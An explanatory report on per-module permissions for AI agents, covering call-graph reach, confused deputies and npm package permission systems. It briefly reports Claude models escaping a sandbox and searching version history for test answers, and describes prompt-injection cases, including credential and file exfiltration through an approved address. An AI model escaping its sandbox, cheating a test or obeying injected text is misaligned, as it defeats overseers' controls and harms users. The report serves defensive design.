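# Restricting AI agents module by module: no access, read-only access and access with approval

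## What it means to restrict an agent module by module

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and carries it out by calling functions. A function might search a customer database, send an email or run a command on a server. Programmers group these functions into modules, and whoever deploys an agent can set one permission for a whole module instead of setting one for each function. The usual choices are to give the agent no access to the module, let it read but not change anything, or let it act only after a person has approved the call.

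A policy of this kind is short, and a manager who has never seen the code can understand it. It is also crude, because functions in the same group may differ widely in the damage they can do, and a function in a permitted group may call one in a forbidden group.

"Module-level containment" is a fair description of the practice, but it is not an established term and has no founding paper. Developers use different names for similar arrangements. *Agentao* (2026), which presents an agent runtime that other programs can embed, has "permission modes", and *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) has "permission tiers". Both start with a permission level for the whole agent. The personal agent in *SemaClaw* (2026) comes closer to having a rule for each group of tools. Tools that ship with the runtime run without the user's consent, but every call to a tool on a user-installed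 server requires it.

### From a model's text to an action

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs a second program, the host, to turn some of that text into actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The host shows the model definitions of the available tools, which are functions the model can call by name with arguments. The model writes a structured call. The host runs the function and returns the result, which may influence the model's next choice. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of a research assistant with a tool named sec_search, which searches company filings and takes a limit on the number of results as one of its arguments. A permission takes effect after the model writes the call and before the host runs it. At that point, a program compares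 the call with a policy and allows it, refuses it or holds it back.

A module is a named group of functions that can be given a single permission. In ordinary software, a module is typically a package, and package permissions existed before agents did. For agents, a module is often a server that offers tools, commonly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published on public MCP servers between November 2024 and February 2026. The 3,854 servers with download counts held 42,498 tools, so a single permission for one of these servers would cover about eleven functions on average.

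Stein also sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Measured by downloads, action tools grew from 27% of use in late 2024 to 65% in early 2026. Nobody observed whether the agents went on to call the tools, but the direction is fairly clear, and it makes drawing the line between reading and changing correctly more important.

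Functions also call other functions. A call graph has an arrow from each function in a system to every function it can call. The agent's direct reach is the set of functions it has permission to call. Its transitive reach is the set of all functions that can run as a result of its calls, which may be much larger.

### Three sources of harm

In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sorts the risks that restrictions are supposed to prevent into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model, and attacks from outside.

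Misuse can be careless or malicious. A user may run a destructive command without understanding it, or may intend the damage. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a deliberate case. A company gives an agent write access across the file system so that it can install software patches. When an insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

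Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic notes that better models do not simply reduce this risk. Stronger models misread situations and make obvious errors less often, but they are better at finding ways to reach their goal that nobody thought to block. The company has seen Claude models escape a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) to finish a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test.

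Outside attackers can use the usual methods of breaking into software as well as prompt injection, which is specific to language models. In prompt injection, text that the agent reads as data steers the model as if it were an instruction. This works because the user's request and the contents of a web page both reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which of them has authority. OWASP, a community project on software security, describes a typical case in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. An assistant has access to a mailbox so that it can summarise incoming mail, and an attacker sends a message telling it to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds to the attacker. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP still ranks prompt injection first among the risks of language models,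 though fewer real incidents have been recorded than that rank would suggest.

The three sources can be hard to tell apart in practice. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. An attacker wrote the instruction, but a legitimate user entered it, so a defence that looks for suspicious content had nothing to find. Blocking the outgoing request would have kept the credentials from leaking, whichever source was responsible.

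### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Anthropic distinguishes between influencing what an agent tends to do and limiting what it is able to do. Training, instructions in the prompt and filters that look for suspicious text influence the agent's behavior. These measures can work very well. On one benchmark of prompt injection, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, a model that Anthropic has since superseded, succeeded about 0.1% of the time. The figure was 5 to 6% after a hundred attempts by an attacker who adapted to the failures. Access limits fix what the agent is able to do, however the model behaves. Anthropic calls this approach "containment". It mostly has sandboxes, virtual machines and network controls in mind, but it also mentions narrower tool permissions and gives read-only access to a database as an example.

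In an incident that Microsoft describes, an agent's prompt forbade it to send customer data out, but the network allowed the request anyway. The prompt could influence the model, but nothing enforced the prohibition. Likewise, a line in the prompt that reads "do not use the admin functions" is not a permission setting, even if the model obeys it for months. According to Stein, the model determines how inclined an agent is to misbehave, and the available tools determine whether that misbehavior causes harm.

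Per-module permissions therefore count as limits on what an agent can do, as long as something other than the model enforces them. Access with approval is harder to classify. It is a real limit, because the call cannot run until someone approves it, but that person can misjudge the request, and people who see many requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic accordingly classes human approval as supervision, not containment.

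All such limits rest on the principle of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. This reasoning holds whatever caused the error, so it readily extends to a program that may go wrong because of a user, an attacker or its own model.

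A permission is surplus if the policy lets the agent call a function that the task does not need. OWASP calls the wider problem excessive agency and traces it to too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the list of risks that OWASP (2026) published in September, for which it checked expert opinion against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, which supports the list, said that expert opinion and the incident record matched most clearly on this risk.

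### The settings

OWASP suggests three remedies in its mailbox case. The developer could choose a mail extension that can't send messages, sign in to the mail service with read-only rights, or have the extension draft messages and let the user review and send each one. An operator can restrict a whole module in the same three ways, by removing access, limiting it to reading or requiring a person's approval.

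An agent with no access to a module, often written as "none" in configuration files, cannot call any of its functions. With read-only access, the agent can call only the functions that someone has classed as not changing anything. With approval-gated access, it can request any function, but each call waits until a person, or an automatic reviewer standing in for one, permits it. With full access, or "open", it can call every function with any arguments, and the call runs at once.

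| Setting | Function classed as reading | Function that changes something |
|---|---|---|
| No access | does not run | does not run |
| Read-only | runs at once | does not run |
| Approval-gated | waits for approval | waits for approval |
| Full access | runs at once | runs at once |

Neither read-only nor approval-gated access is stricter overall. When an operator moves a module from read-only to approval-gated access, the agent needs approval to use functions that it could previously read with freely, but it can also make changes that were previously blocked, if they are approved.

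The table also lacks a combination that many products use, in which agents can read without approval but need approval to make changes. Claude Code originally worked this way. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, works this way by default. Its agents can read logs and documentation freely, but they need the user's approval to submit a workflow or write outside the user's own project files. This policy is sensible, but it treats functions in the same module differently depending on what they do, so it loses some of the simplicity of a single setting per module.

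Read-only access depends on somebody deciding which functions change nothing. Under MCP, that is normally the server's author, who can attach a read-only label to each tool. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) stress that the label is a hint, which a careless or dishonest author can get wrong. A tool without any labels is treated as one that may change or destroy things. The same maintainers report that about 17% of users turn on the read-only mode offered by the code-hosting service GitHub.

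### A support agent with twelve functions

From here on, this report uses the invented example of a company that sells subscriptions and has an agent that answers its customers' emails. The agent's software contains twelve functions in four modules. Five of the functions read information and seven change something. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a similar scenario, in which an attacker gets into a system that sorts support tickets and from there reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

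| Module | Functions that read | Functions that change something | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | find_customer, read_history | update_address | read-only |
| Billing | read_invoice | issue_refund, change_plan | approval-gated |
| Mail | read_inbox | draft_reply, send_reply | full access |
| Admin | read_log | run_script, delete_account | no access |

The policy is easy to justify. The agent has to look up customers but has no reason to edit their records. It should move money only with a person's approval. Its whole job is to answer mail, and the admin functions are for engineers.

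Under these restrictions, the agent can call five functions without approval: find_customer, read_history, read_inbox, draft_reply and send_reply. It needs approval for all three billing functions, and it cannot call update_address or the three admin functions.

Setting permissions by module has some odd results, even when the policy is applied correctly. The agent needs a person's approval to read an invoice, although reading it changes nothing, but can send an email to anyone without asking. It can read a customer's message about a new address but can't enter the address. Tools in the same module share a setting, so read_invoice requires approval because issue_refund does.

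The policy omits three facts about the code. First, issue_refund calls send_reply to tell the customer that the money is on its way. Second, change_plan calls run_script, a general executor (a function that can do nearly anything its arguments describe) in the module the agent has no access to. Third, find_customer, which the policy classes as reading, writes a "last viewed" time into the customer's record whenever the agent looks someone up.

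## Which functions an agent can reach, directly and through other functions

Two of the three facts that the support agent's policy omits are calls in the call graph: issue_refund calls send_reply, and change_plan calls run_script. The first call is harmless because the agent can already send mail, but the second lets the agent reach the one module that the operator meant to close. A small formal model can be used to work out which functions an agent can reach through such calls.

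### Direct and transitive reach

Let *F* be the set of functions in the call graph and *E* the set of its arrows. A map *m* assigns each function to its module, and the policy *p* assigns each module its setting. A function *f* is in the direct reach *D* if its module's setting, *p*(*m*(*f*)), is full access or approval-gated, or if that setting is read-only and someone has classed *f* as reading.

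The transitive reach *R* is the smallest set that contains *D* and is closed under *E*, meaning that if *f* is in *R* and can call *g*, then *g* is also in *R*. "Smallest" is needed because the set of all functions also meets both conditions. To find *R*, a program starts with *D* and keeps adding functions that a member of the set can call until there are none left to add.

For the support agent, *D* contains eight functions: the five it can call freely and the three billing functions that need approval. The first round adds run_script, because change_plan calls it. Since run_script is a general executor, it needs an arrow to every function in the system, so the second round adds update_address, read_log and delete_account. The agent's transitive reach is therefore all twelve functions.

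Approval does little to prevent this. The approver sees a request to change a customer's plan, which looks routine, and permits it. The host then runs change_plan, and the approver gets no second request when run_script starts.

*R* is an upper bound, because an arrow means only that one function can call another with some arguments in some circumstances. If change_plan always passes the same fixed script to run_script, the agent can't use it to delete an account, even if the graph shows a path to deletion. But if change_plan pastes text from the agent into the script, the agent may well be able to delete one. A finer graph would have separate arrows for calls with different arguments.

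Adding an arrow can enlarge *R* but never shrink it. Suppose a programmer rewrote change_plan last month and added its first call to run_script. The agent's transitive reach would have grown from eight functions to twelve that day, even though nobody changed the policy.

### Checking the agent's own calls or every crossing

"No access to Admin" can mean two things. It can mean that the host refuses a call to an admin function when the agent itself writes the call. The agent's reach is then *R*, with no arrows removed from *E*. Or it can mean that no admin function may run on the agent's behalf, which requires checking every call from one module to another. In the model, this second meaning removes from *E* every arrow that goes from one module to another and ends at a function outside *D*.

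| Billing calls approved | Functions that can run if only the agent's calls are checked | Functions that can run if every crossing is checked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| issue_refund | 6 | 6 |
| change_plan | 12 | 6 |
| All three | 12 | 8 |

The second reading closes the gap, but it also breaks change_plan, which stops when it reaches its call to run_script. If it has already charged the customer, the customer has paid for a plan that never took effect. The operator can open the Admin module to the agent, which is worse than the original problem, or have a programmer rewrite change_plan so that it no longer needs a script runner. The operator can also make an exception for this one call, ideally limited to one fixed script. Designers of package permissions in ordinary software face the same choice.

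Checking only calls between modules also misses calls within a module. That is fine if the module is fully open or closed to the agent. But in a read-only module, a function classed as read-only could change something by calling another function in the same module, and that call would not be checked.

By default, common agent frameworks don't restrict which functions a tool can call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex look up the tool the model named and run it, usually after checking that the arguments have the right form. Whatever the tool then calls runs as ordinary program code with the application's own rights.

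### The confused deputy

Under the first reading, change_plan has a permission that the agent lacks and uses it at the agent's request. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users of its compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so it had permission to write files there. Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the name of the billing file entered it as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

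That licence was in effect a permission for a whole module, because it let the compiler write to every file in the directory when it needed to write to only one.

Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler couldn't refuse to write files in other directories, because users had good reasons to put output there. It couldn't refuse its own directory by name, because the code predated that name and some users had legitimate access to files there. A check for the billing file alone would have left the other sensitive files exposed. The operating system's rules for opening a file kept growing, and at last count contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

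Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. He favours capabilities as the remedy. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to give.

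An agent can itself be the deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines this as the case where the agent is allowed to access a resource but the user who gave the command is not. In its example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and an agent with administrative rights looks it up. A support agent can also be in the middle of a chain of deputies, where a customer's email steers the agent and the agent steers change_plan.

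In Mellafe Zuvic's test, LangChain received a fixed model output that called update_payout_account with an attacker's account number as the argument, and the framework's default code applied the change to a mock merchant system. The agent had permission to use the tool. No code compared the account with a list of the merchant's own accounts, and none of the frameworks in the audit makes this check by default, although developers can add one. The harm came entirely from the argument, not from a hidden call to another function.

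### Why a list of banned names fails

Many operators restrict an agent by listing the functions it must not use. The list removes those functions from *D*, but it works only if no function left in *D* can call them, either directly or through other functions.

*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) compares a word search with a call-graph check on a trading application whose AI component was never supposed to place an order. The existing tests searched one source file for forbidden words such as "place_order", but that name no longer occurred anywhere in the code, and the functions that placed and sold orders were not on the list. Takashita wrote a checker that builds the call graph from the source code, computes what each entry point can reach, and fails if an entry point reaches a power that nobody has declared for it. Takashita then planted eight holes in a copy of the program.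 The checker caught all of them, while the word list caught two. The word list missed, for instance, a forbidden call under another name and one that went through a helper function.

The eight-out-of-eight result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person wrote the program, the checker and the holes. A note-taking application, also by Takashita, was a better test. The checker at first found three entry points that reached something dangerous, when 11 of the 38 did. Its graph lacked the arrows for the others because it had not followed two features of the programming language that the trading application never used. Takashita reports this limitation, which applies to every tool of this kind.

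In the trading application, permissions also had to depend on a function's arguments. The first set of rules forbade the AI to change settings, and four of the five entry points failed because the AI used the same file-writing function to record its own activity. Takashita had to treat "write to the log" and "write to the account ledger" as separate permissions, although the code calls one function for both.

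Restricting an agent by listing function names works least well when the agent can call a general executor, a tool that runs any code or command it is given. If the support agent could call run_script directly, banning delete_account would achieve nothing, because a script could delete accounts too. The command-line shell that nearly every coding agent has is a general executor.

### An inventory of one coding agent

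In the same paper, Takashita examined the tools available to a commercial coding agent during a single session in its hosted environment. At Takashita's request, the agent listed every tool its host offered and noted whether each was visible at the start or only after a search that loads further tools. It also sorted the tools into ten classes of effect, such as writing a file, publishing something or contacting a person. It counted 143 tools, of which 43 were visible at the start and 100 only after a search.

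The 43 tools in the opening list covered all ten classes of effects, and the shell alone covered five. The 100 later tools added no new classes, although Takashita had expected them to have effects that someone who inspected only the opening list would miss.

Takashita next tried banning effects by name. For each class of effect, Takashita removed every tool that could produce it except the shell, then checked whether the agent could still produce it. The agent could still write files, start processes, reach the network, change the code repository and read secrets stored in the environment. It could not change an outside service, publish, contact a person, start another agent or schedule a later action, because those actions need credentials that the shell did not have.

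Removing only the shell would have denied the agent just one class, reading secrets. But for starting processes, reaching the network and changing the repository, the shell was the only suitable tool visible at the start, and the alternatives were all among the 100 that the agent had to search for. Removing both the shell and the search tool would therefore have denied it four classes, a better result than either step alone would suggest.

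This inventory is thin evidence about coding agents in general. Takashita calls it "a reading, not an audit". It covers one session, and the agent classified the tools from their descriptions, which nobody checked by running the tools. It also leaves out the product's permission checks on individual calls, so an effect counts as reachable even if a person would have had to approve it. The finding about the shell doesn't depend much on these details, because shells are designed to run arbitrary commands.

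### Tools that start agents or find more tools

When an agent has a tool that starts another agent with direct reach *D′*, the reach of the pair is the closure of *D* and *D′* together. This adds no functions if the second agent has no tools that the first lacks, but if it has additional tools, the first agent has raised its own authority. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes this risk for worker agents that can create delegates with broader tool access.

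The extra authority can also arise when one agent hands a task to another without passing on its restrictions. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without the read-only restriction. The finance agent holds a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can confirm who is calling but can't detect that the user asked only for a summary.

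Even an agent that starts exact copies of itself creates a problem, because the number of agents can grow. Takashita uses standard probability theory to model a case where each agent tries to start *b* others and the approver permits each attempt independently with probability *p*, so that each agent has *bp* successors on average. If *bp* is at most 1, the population is certain to die out, and above 1 it may grow without limit. With eight attempts per agent, *bp* exceeds 1 if the approver permits more than one request in eight. In a simulation of that case, no run reached 100,000 agents when *bp* was 0.9, but 21% of runs did when it was 1.1. Capping the total number of agent starts at 4,096 stopped every run even when *bp* was 2. The study used no real agents, and approvers who remember what they have refused would not decide independently, but the advice to cap total starts still seems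 sound.

A tool that finds further tools can add functions to *F*. Under a list of banned names, each newly found tool is available until someone bans it. A policy by module that gives unlisted modules no access keeps the tools of an unknown server out of *D*. It does not help when the owner of a permitted server adds a tool, because the new tool takes on the module's existing setting. The code behind an existing tool name can also change. Anthropic points out that a user can read the code of a locally installed tool and fix its version, whereas a tool on someone else's server can change its behaviour at any time after the user has approved it. In the model, such a change may add arrows to *E* that the operator cannot see.

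### Connections that the model makes

The support agent's code has no arrow from read_inbox to change_plan, because neither function calls the other. The model can still connect them by reading an email that read_inbox has returned and writing a call to change_plan with arguments taken from that email. This doesn't add a function to *R*, since the agent could already call both, but it lets the email's sender choose the arguments. If change_plan pastes the plan name into its script, text from a customer's email can end up in a script that runs in the Admin module.

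Programs that trace data through code have trouble when the data passes through a language model, as Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*. To follow data through a function, an analyser needs a summary of how the function's outputs depend on its inputs, which it normally gets by reading the code. A call to a language model has no such code to read, so analysers either stop tracking the data at the model or assume that everything that goes in comes out again. Xu and colleagues sorted what models do with inserted text into 25 types, from copying it word for word to ignoring it, and used these as the missing summary. Their method scored 81.7% on a measure that penalises both missed flows and false alarms, where 100% is best, against 47.5% for assuming that everything passes through.

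*AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws the model's connections as a separate graph, in which an arrow from one tool to another means that the first tool's output can supply data the second needs. The program discards pairs of tools with incompatible data types, then asks a language model whether each remaining pair makes sense, given the tools' descriptions. The researchers tested it on four agents with 233 functions between them, for which they had drawn the correct graphs by hand. These graphs had 720 arrows, about 5% of all the ordered pairs that the four toolsets allow. The program found 653 of the arrows and added 42 that do not exist. Most of the 67 it missed involved dependencies or unusual data formats that the tools' definitions did not make clear.

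The graph helps find paths worth testing. Lin and colleagues ran five existing agents, including Claude Code and Codex, along paths from a tool that reads private data to one that sends data to an outsider. In 759 of the 2,337 tests in which the agent followed the intended path, it sent more data than the user had asked for or the task required, so read access can lead to a leak. All five agents used the same underlying model, so the results reflect the software around the model more than the products as sold. The graph goes out of date when tools change while the agent is running.

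### What static analysis finds and misses

Static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, can recover many of these connections before anyone deploys the agent. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an analyser for agents written in Python with any of five common frameworks. The analyser builds a graph showing which tools, prompts and memory belong to an agent, where control can pass next, and where data can flow. In the paper's example, a research agent can itself only search the web, but it can hand its work to a second agent that can send email. The graph includes email, which a list of the first agent's tools would omit, and the approval step in front of it.

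Wang and colleagues ran the analyser on 5,399 public projects to find paths by which text in a prompt could influence the arguments of a sensitive tool. It reported 4,357 such paths in 238 projects. Sending data out was the most common effect, ahead of file access, database queries and running commands. The researchers checked 100 of the reports by hand and confirmed 73. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path was real but the analyser had flagged a fairly harmless tool, such as one that only read a file or ran a read-only database query.

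They also inspected 100 agents that had powerful tools but no reported risks, and found nine risks that the analyser had missed. The main causes were tools that the program attaches only while running and custom wrappers around commands. A larger gap for present purposes is that the analyser does not look inside the tools' own code. On the support agent, it would find the arrow from the agent to change_plan but miss the one from change_plan to run_script. Takashita's checker would find that second arrow, so an operator who wants the whole path needs both kinds of analysis.

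*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) describes an analyser that finds each sensitive operation in the code, such as running a command or writing a file, and works backwards to look for evidence that an agent's input can influence it and that some check guards it. In 67 projects, the analyser found 23,866 sensitive operations. It traced an input to 41% of them and found signs of a guard for 13%. For calls to external tools, the figures were 11% and 1%.

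These percentages are not a count of unprotected operations, because the analysis is mostly local and can miss guards elsewhere in the program and tools that register themselves at run time. It also recovered no information about the privileges with which the operations run. Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was still under review, and the other 20 did not qualify as vulnerabilities because of existing guards or limits on use. A path in the graph is therefore a reason to inspect the code, which often turns out to be fine. The figures for external tools are probably low because the analyser could detect little there. This is a problem because those are the calls that a policy by module is meant to govern.

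### Everything behind a permitted destination

An operator may not know all the functions in *F* even when the list of modules is short. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only approved internet addresses. One of these was Anthropic's API, api.anthropic.com, which the product needs to work.

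The attack began with a malicious file in the user's working folder. The file contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the attacker's key to upload them through the approved address. The program that filtered outgoing traffic let the request through because its destination was on the list, and the files arrived in the attacker's account.

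The filter worked as its designers intended. They had thought of the list of approved addresses as places the agent could contact. Anthropic now thinks of it as a "capability grant", a permission to use every function that an approved address offers. In the formal model, the address was a module with full access. The operators had in mind the function that sends a prompt to Claude, but the module also contained one that uploads files to any account whose key the caller holds.

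Removing the module would have disabled the product, so Anthropic narrowed what could pass through it. A new filter inside the virtual machine accepts only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine. Like Hardy's capabilities, this ties the destination to the authority behind the request. The filter has to be inside the machine because the server can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

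## Permissions for whole packages in ordinary software

Programmers had to deal with calls between modules long before there were agents, because most applications consist largely of code that other people wrote. A JavaScript application that runs on Node.js, outside a web browser, typically gets this code from npm, a public registry of packages. *NodeShield* (Cornelissen and Balliu, 2025) cites research showing that an npm package relies on 79 others on average, from 40 different maintainers. Each package runs with all of the application's authority, so a package that only formats dates can read files and contact other computers if the application can.

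Attackers publish malicious updates to packages that many applications already use. *Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System* (Ferreira, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes one such case. A stranger offered to help maintain a popular package named event-stream, and its original developer handed over the account. An update then stole users' bitcoins, and nobody noticed for two and a half months, during which the package was downloaded eight million times. Sandboxing doesn't help much, because a sandbox limits the application as a whole, and the application often has good reasons to use the network.

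Several research groups have therefore given each package its own permissions. Their systems are the closest technical precedents for restricting an agent module by module, but most of them limit what a package can do to everything else, whereas an agent's policy limits what the agent can do with the package.

### Restricting one call and everything it runs

The policies in *Enclosure* (Ghosn, Kogias and colleagues, 2021) look most like an agent's, because they list modules and give each one a setting. An enclosure is a function with a policy that marks packages with one of four levels of access and lists the kinds of system call the function may make. System calls are requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection.

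| Mark | Read the package's data | Change its variables | Call its functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| U (invisible) | no | no | no |
| R | yes | no | no |
| RW | yes | yes | no |
| RWX | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose an application uses an outside library to invert a confidential picture. The developer wraps the call to the library in an enclosure. By default, the enclosed code can use the packages it imports, directly or through other packages, and can't make system calls. The developer adds a read-only (R) mark for the package that holds the picture. When the program reaches the call, it switches to a restricted view of memory, which the processor enforces. The library can read the picture and return an inverted copy, but it can't alter the original or send it anywhere. If the library tries to access the application's private key, which is in a package outside its view, the whole program stops.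 When the call ends, the program returns to its earlier view.

The R mark is stricter than read-only access for an agent because it allows data to be read but forbids every function call. Nobody has to decide which functions change nothing. But the mark works only for data in the program's own memory, and the customer records an agent uses are usually on another machine, where the agent can reach them only by calling functions.

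Enclosed code can call another enclosure, but the inner one can only keep or tighten the restriction. New threads inherit the restriction. This prevents the confused deputy problem, because the restriction applies to every function in the chain of calls. If the host ran the support agent's change_plan inside an enclosure that marked the Admin module U, the call to run_script would stop the program. Under the default policy, the call would succeed, because the default view includes everything Billing imports. This view is roughly the transitive reach, measured in packages instead of functions. Without system calls, though, the script could do little outside the program.

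Ghosn and colleagues built enclosures for the Go language with two kinds of hardware support. One tags regions of memory with keys, and it slowed three test programs by factors of 1.02 to 1.12. The other runs the program in a virtual machine, where system calls are slow, and the factors were 1.05 to 2.01. A prototype for Python slowed its test program by a factor of about 18. Python stores in each object a count of the references to it, so even reading an object involves a write, and each of these writes needed a switch out of the enclosure and back. In a simulation without those switches, the slowdown was a factor of about 1.4.

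An enclosure cannot share only part of a package. If a package holds both a secret and something that untrusted code needs, a programmer has to split the package in two. The support agent's Billing module has the same problem, because read_invoice and issue_refund share a setting.

Enclosures also can't guarantee secrecy when the same code needs both a secret and system calls. Ghosn and colleagues recreated an attack in which a package for logging in to remote servers sent users' credentials to someone else. They stopped it by giving the package a ready-made connection and forbidding it to open others. But the server at the other end of that connection could still pass the credentials on.

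### Labels that cover everything a package imports

Ferreira and colleagues wanted a system that npm could adopt without changes to existing packages. Their system has only four permissions. Three cover the network, the file system and control of other processes. The fourth, "all", covers language features that could get around the other three, such as eval, a function that runs text as code.

A package may import only from packages whose permissions are a subset of its own. Otherwise, a package without network permission could gain network access by importing a package that had it. Because of this rule, a package's label covers everything it imports, directly or indirectly, and a developer can read the label without inspecting those other packages. Under the same rule, Billing would need every permission that Admin has, so the operator would learn about the connection before giving the agent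 access.

In *PermRust*, Gehring, Rehms and Tschorsch (2025) apply the same idea to individual functions. A function must have every permission held by the functions it calls, and the Rust compiler checks this before the program runs. The check adds no run-time overhead, but the system is a proof of concept that Gehring et al. have not yet evaluated.

A drawback of the subset rule is that permissions spread from packages to those that import them. Ferreira and colleagues inferred the permissions of 604,159 npm packages from their code. They found that 31.9% needed no permissions, so the system could fully protect applications from malicious updates to these packages that tried to gain some. Another 58.7% needed "all", which leaves a package unrestricted. Of all packages, 21.9% used the dangerous features themselves, while 36.8% needed "all" because of something they imported. The 31.9% figure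 may be somewhat too low, because a manual check of 30 packages found seven to which the inference had given "all" unnecessarily.

The researchers replayed three real attacks, including the one on event-stream. All three failed because the previous version of each package was labelled as needing no permissions, and the malicious version inherited that label.

The system could also save developers from reviewing every update. Over a year, the 100 npm packages that others depend on most, together with their own dependencies, had 5,042 updates, 52% of which were to packages that needed no permissions before or after. The paper's introduction gives this figure for 120 popular packages and applications, but its detailed results show that it covers only the 100 packages. For the 20 applications, the average was only 6%, which is the better guide for someone who runs an application. Only 27 of the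 5,042 updates needed more permissions than the version before, so requests for additional permissions would at least be rare enough to take seriously.

The slowdown averaged 0.2% over the 20 applications, and the worst case was 1.3%. It is so small because the system mainly checks imports, which are few, and not calls. Ferreira and colleagues considered checking every call between modules and rejected it for three reasons:

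- To track calls across a boundary, the system must wrap the objects that cross it. Earlier work that isolated just one package this way reported a slowdown of about 20%.
- Node.js packages constantly use callbacks. One package gives another a function to run when, say, a file has loaded. That call crosses the boundary in the opposite direction, so both packages would need the same permissions.
- Wrapped objects don't behave exactly like the originals, which broke many existing packages in the researchers' prototype. A full version would also need deep changes to Node.js.

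Exceptions for callbacks would probably allow much of what the stricter rule was meant to stop. The chosen design explicitly leaves this gap open, so a package may use any object that another package passes to it, even one it could not have imported itself. The package that passes the object is responsible for the consequences.

Cornelissen and Balliu avoid the upward spread of permissions by keeping two lists for each package. At run time, a package gets only the permissions its own code needs, out of seven kinds. The developer who reviews the package sees a longer list, which adds the permissions of everything it depends on. The package can still use its dependencies' permissions indirectly, but the developer has at least seen them and agreed. In tests, the system stopped 66 of 67 samples of known malicious packages. An agent's host could similarly enforce settings on what the agent can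 reach directly and show the operator what it can reach indirectly as well.

### Permissions for single fields

A package can also do harm without a malicious author. *Preventing Dynamic Library Compromise on Node.js via RWX-Based Privilege Reduction* (Vasilakis, Staicu and colleagues, 2021) considers benign libraries that an attacker subverts through their input, which is closer to prompt injection. Its example is a library that turns text into objects by passing it to eval, so an attacker who supplies the text can run their own code. The npm permission system can't prevent this, because a library that uses eval needs the "all" permission.

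Mir, the system that Vasilakis and colleagues built, gives a library read, write and execute permissions for individual fields of anything outside it. The example library may execute the logging module's info function, read its list of levels and overwrite its current level, but can't do anything else with that module. A separate permission controls which modules the library may import.

Writing thousands of these permissions by hand would be tedious, so Mir infers them from the source code. A name that the library never uses gets no permission. If the library calls eval but never uses the file system, an attacker's code run through eval can't open a file. An earlier version of the work, *MIR* (2020), tested an extreme case with more than 800 attacks on a library that only ran whatever text it received. The permissions left the attacker with little more than arithmetic and text handling.

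This result qualifies the previous section's point about general executors, because an operator can restrict the environment an executor's code runs in. A command-line shell is harder to confine than eval because it starts separate programs. Cornelissen and Balliu treat permission to start a program as potentially including every other permission, because the program can bypass their checks entirely.

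Inferring permissions from source code fails when a program computes names as it runs. One library in the 2020 tests looped over all the functions of the file-system module to make a new version of each, and the analysis missed 135 of the permissions the library needed. Loading each library once and recording what it accessed solved most such cases, reducing the missing permissions across 50 libraries from 175 to 7.

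In the 2021 evaluation, Mir stopped 61 of 63 attacks and slowed programs by 1.93% on average. Vasilakis and colleagues also measured how much privilege it removed. Let *P*<sub>base</sub> be the set of all permissions a library has by default, where each member is one field paired with one kind of access, and let *P*<sub>Mir</sub> be the set that Mir leaves it. The reduction is

|*P*<sub>base</sub>| / |*P*<sub>Mir</sub>|

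and it averaged 143.48 over more than 1,000 libraries.

A large ratio does not necessarily mean a large gain in safety. The 2020 version gives every permission the same weight, so printing a message counts as much as writing a file. The measure also ignores indirect calls, as in the researchers' example of a main program that is not allowed to call eval but can call the library that does. The researchers say this omission makes their figure conservative, but it seems more likely to make the system look safer than it is, because counting indirect calls would enlarge *P*<sub>Mir</sub> and lower the ratio.

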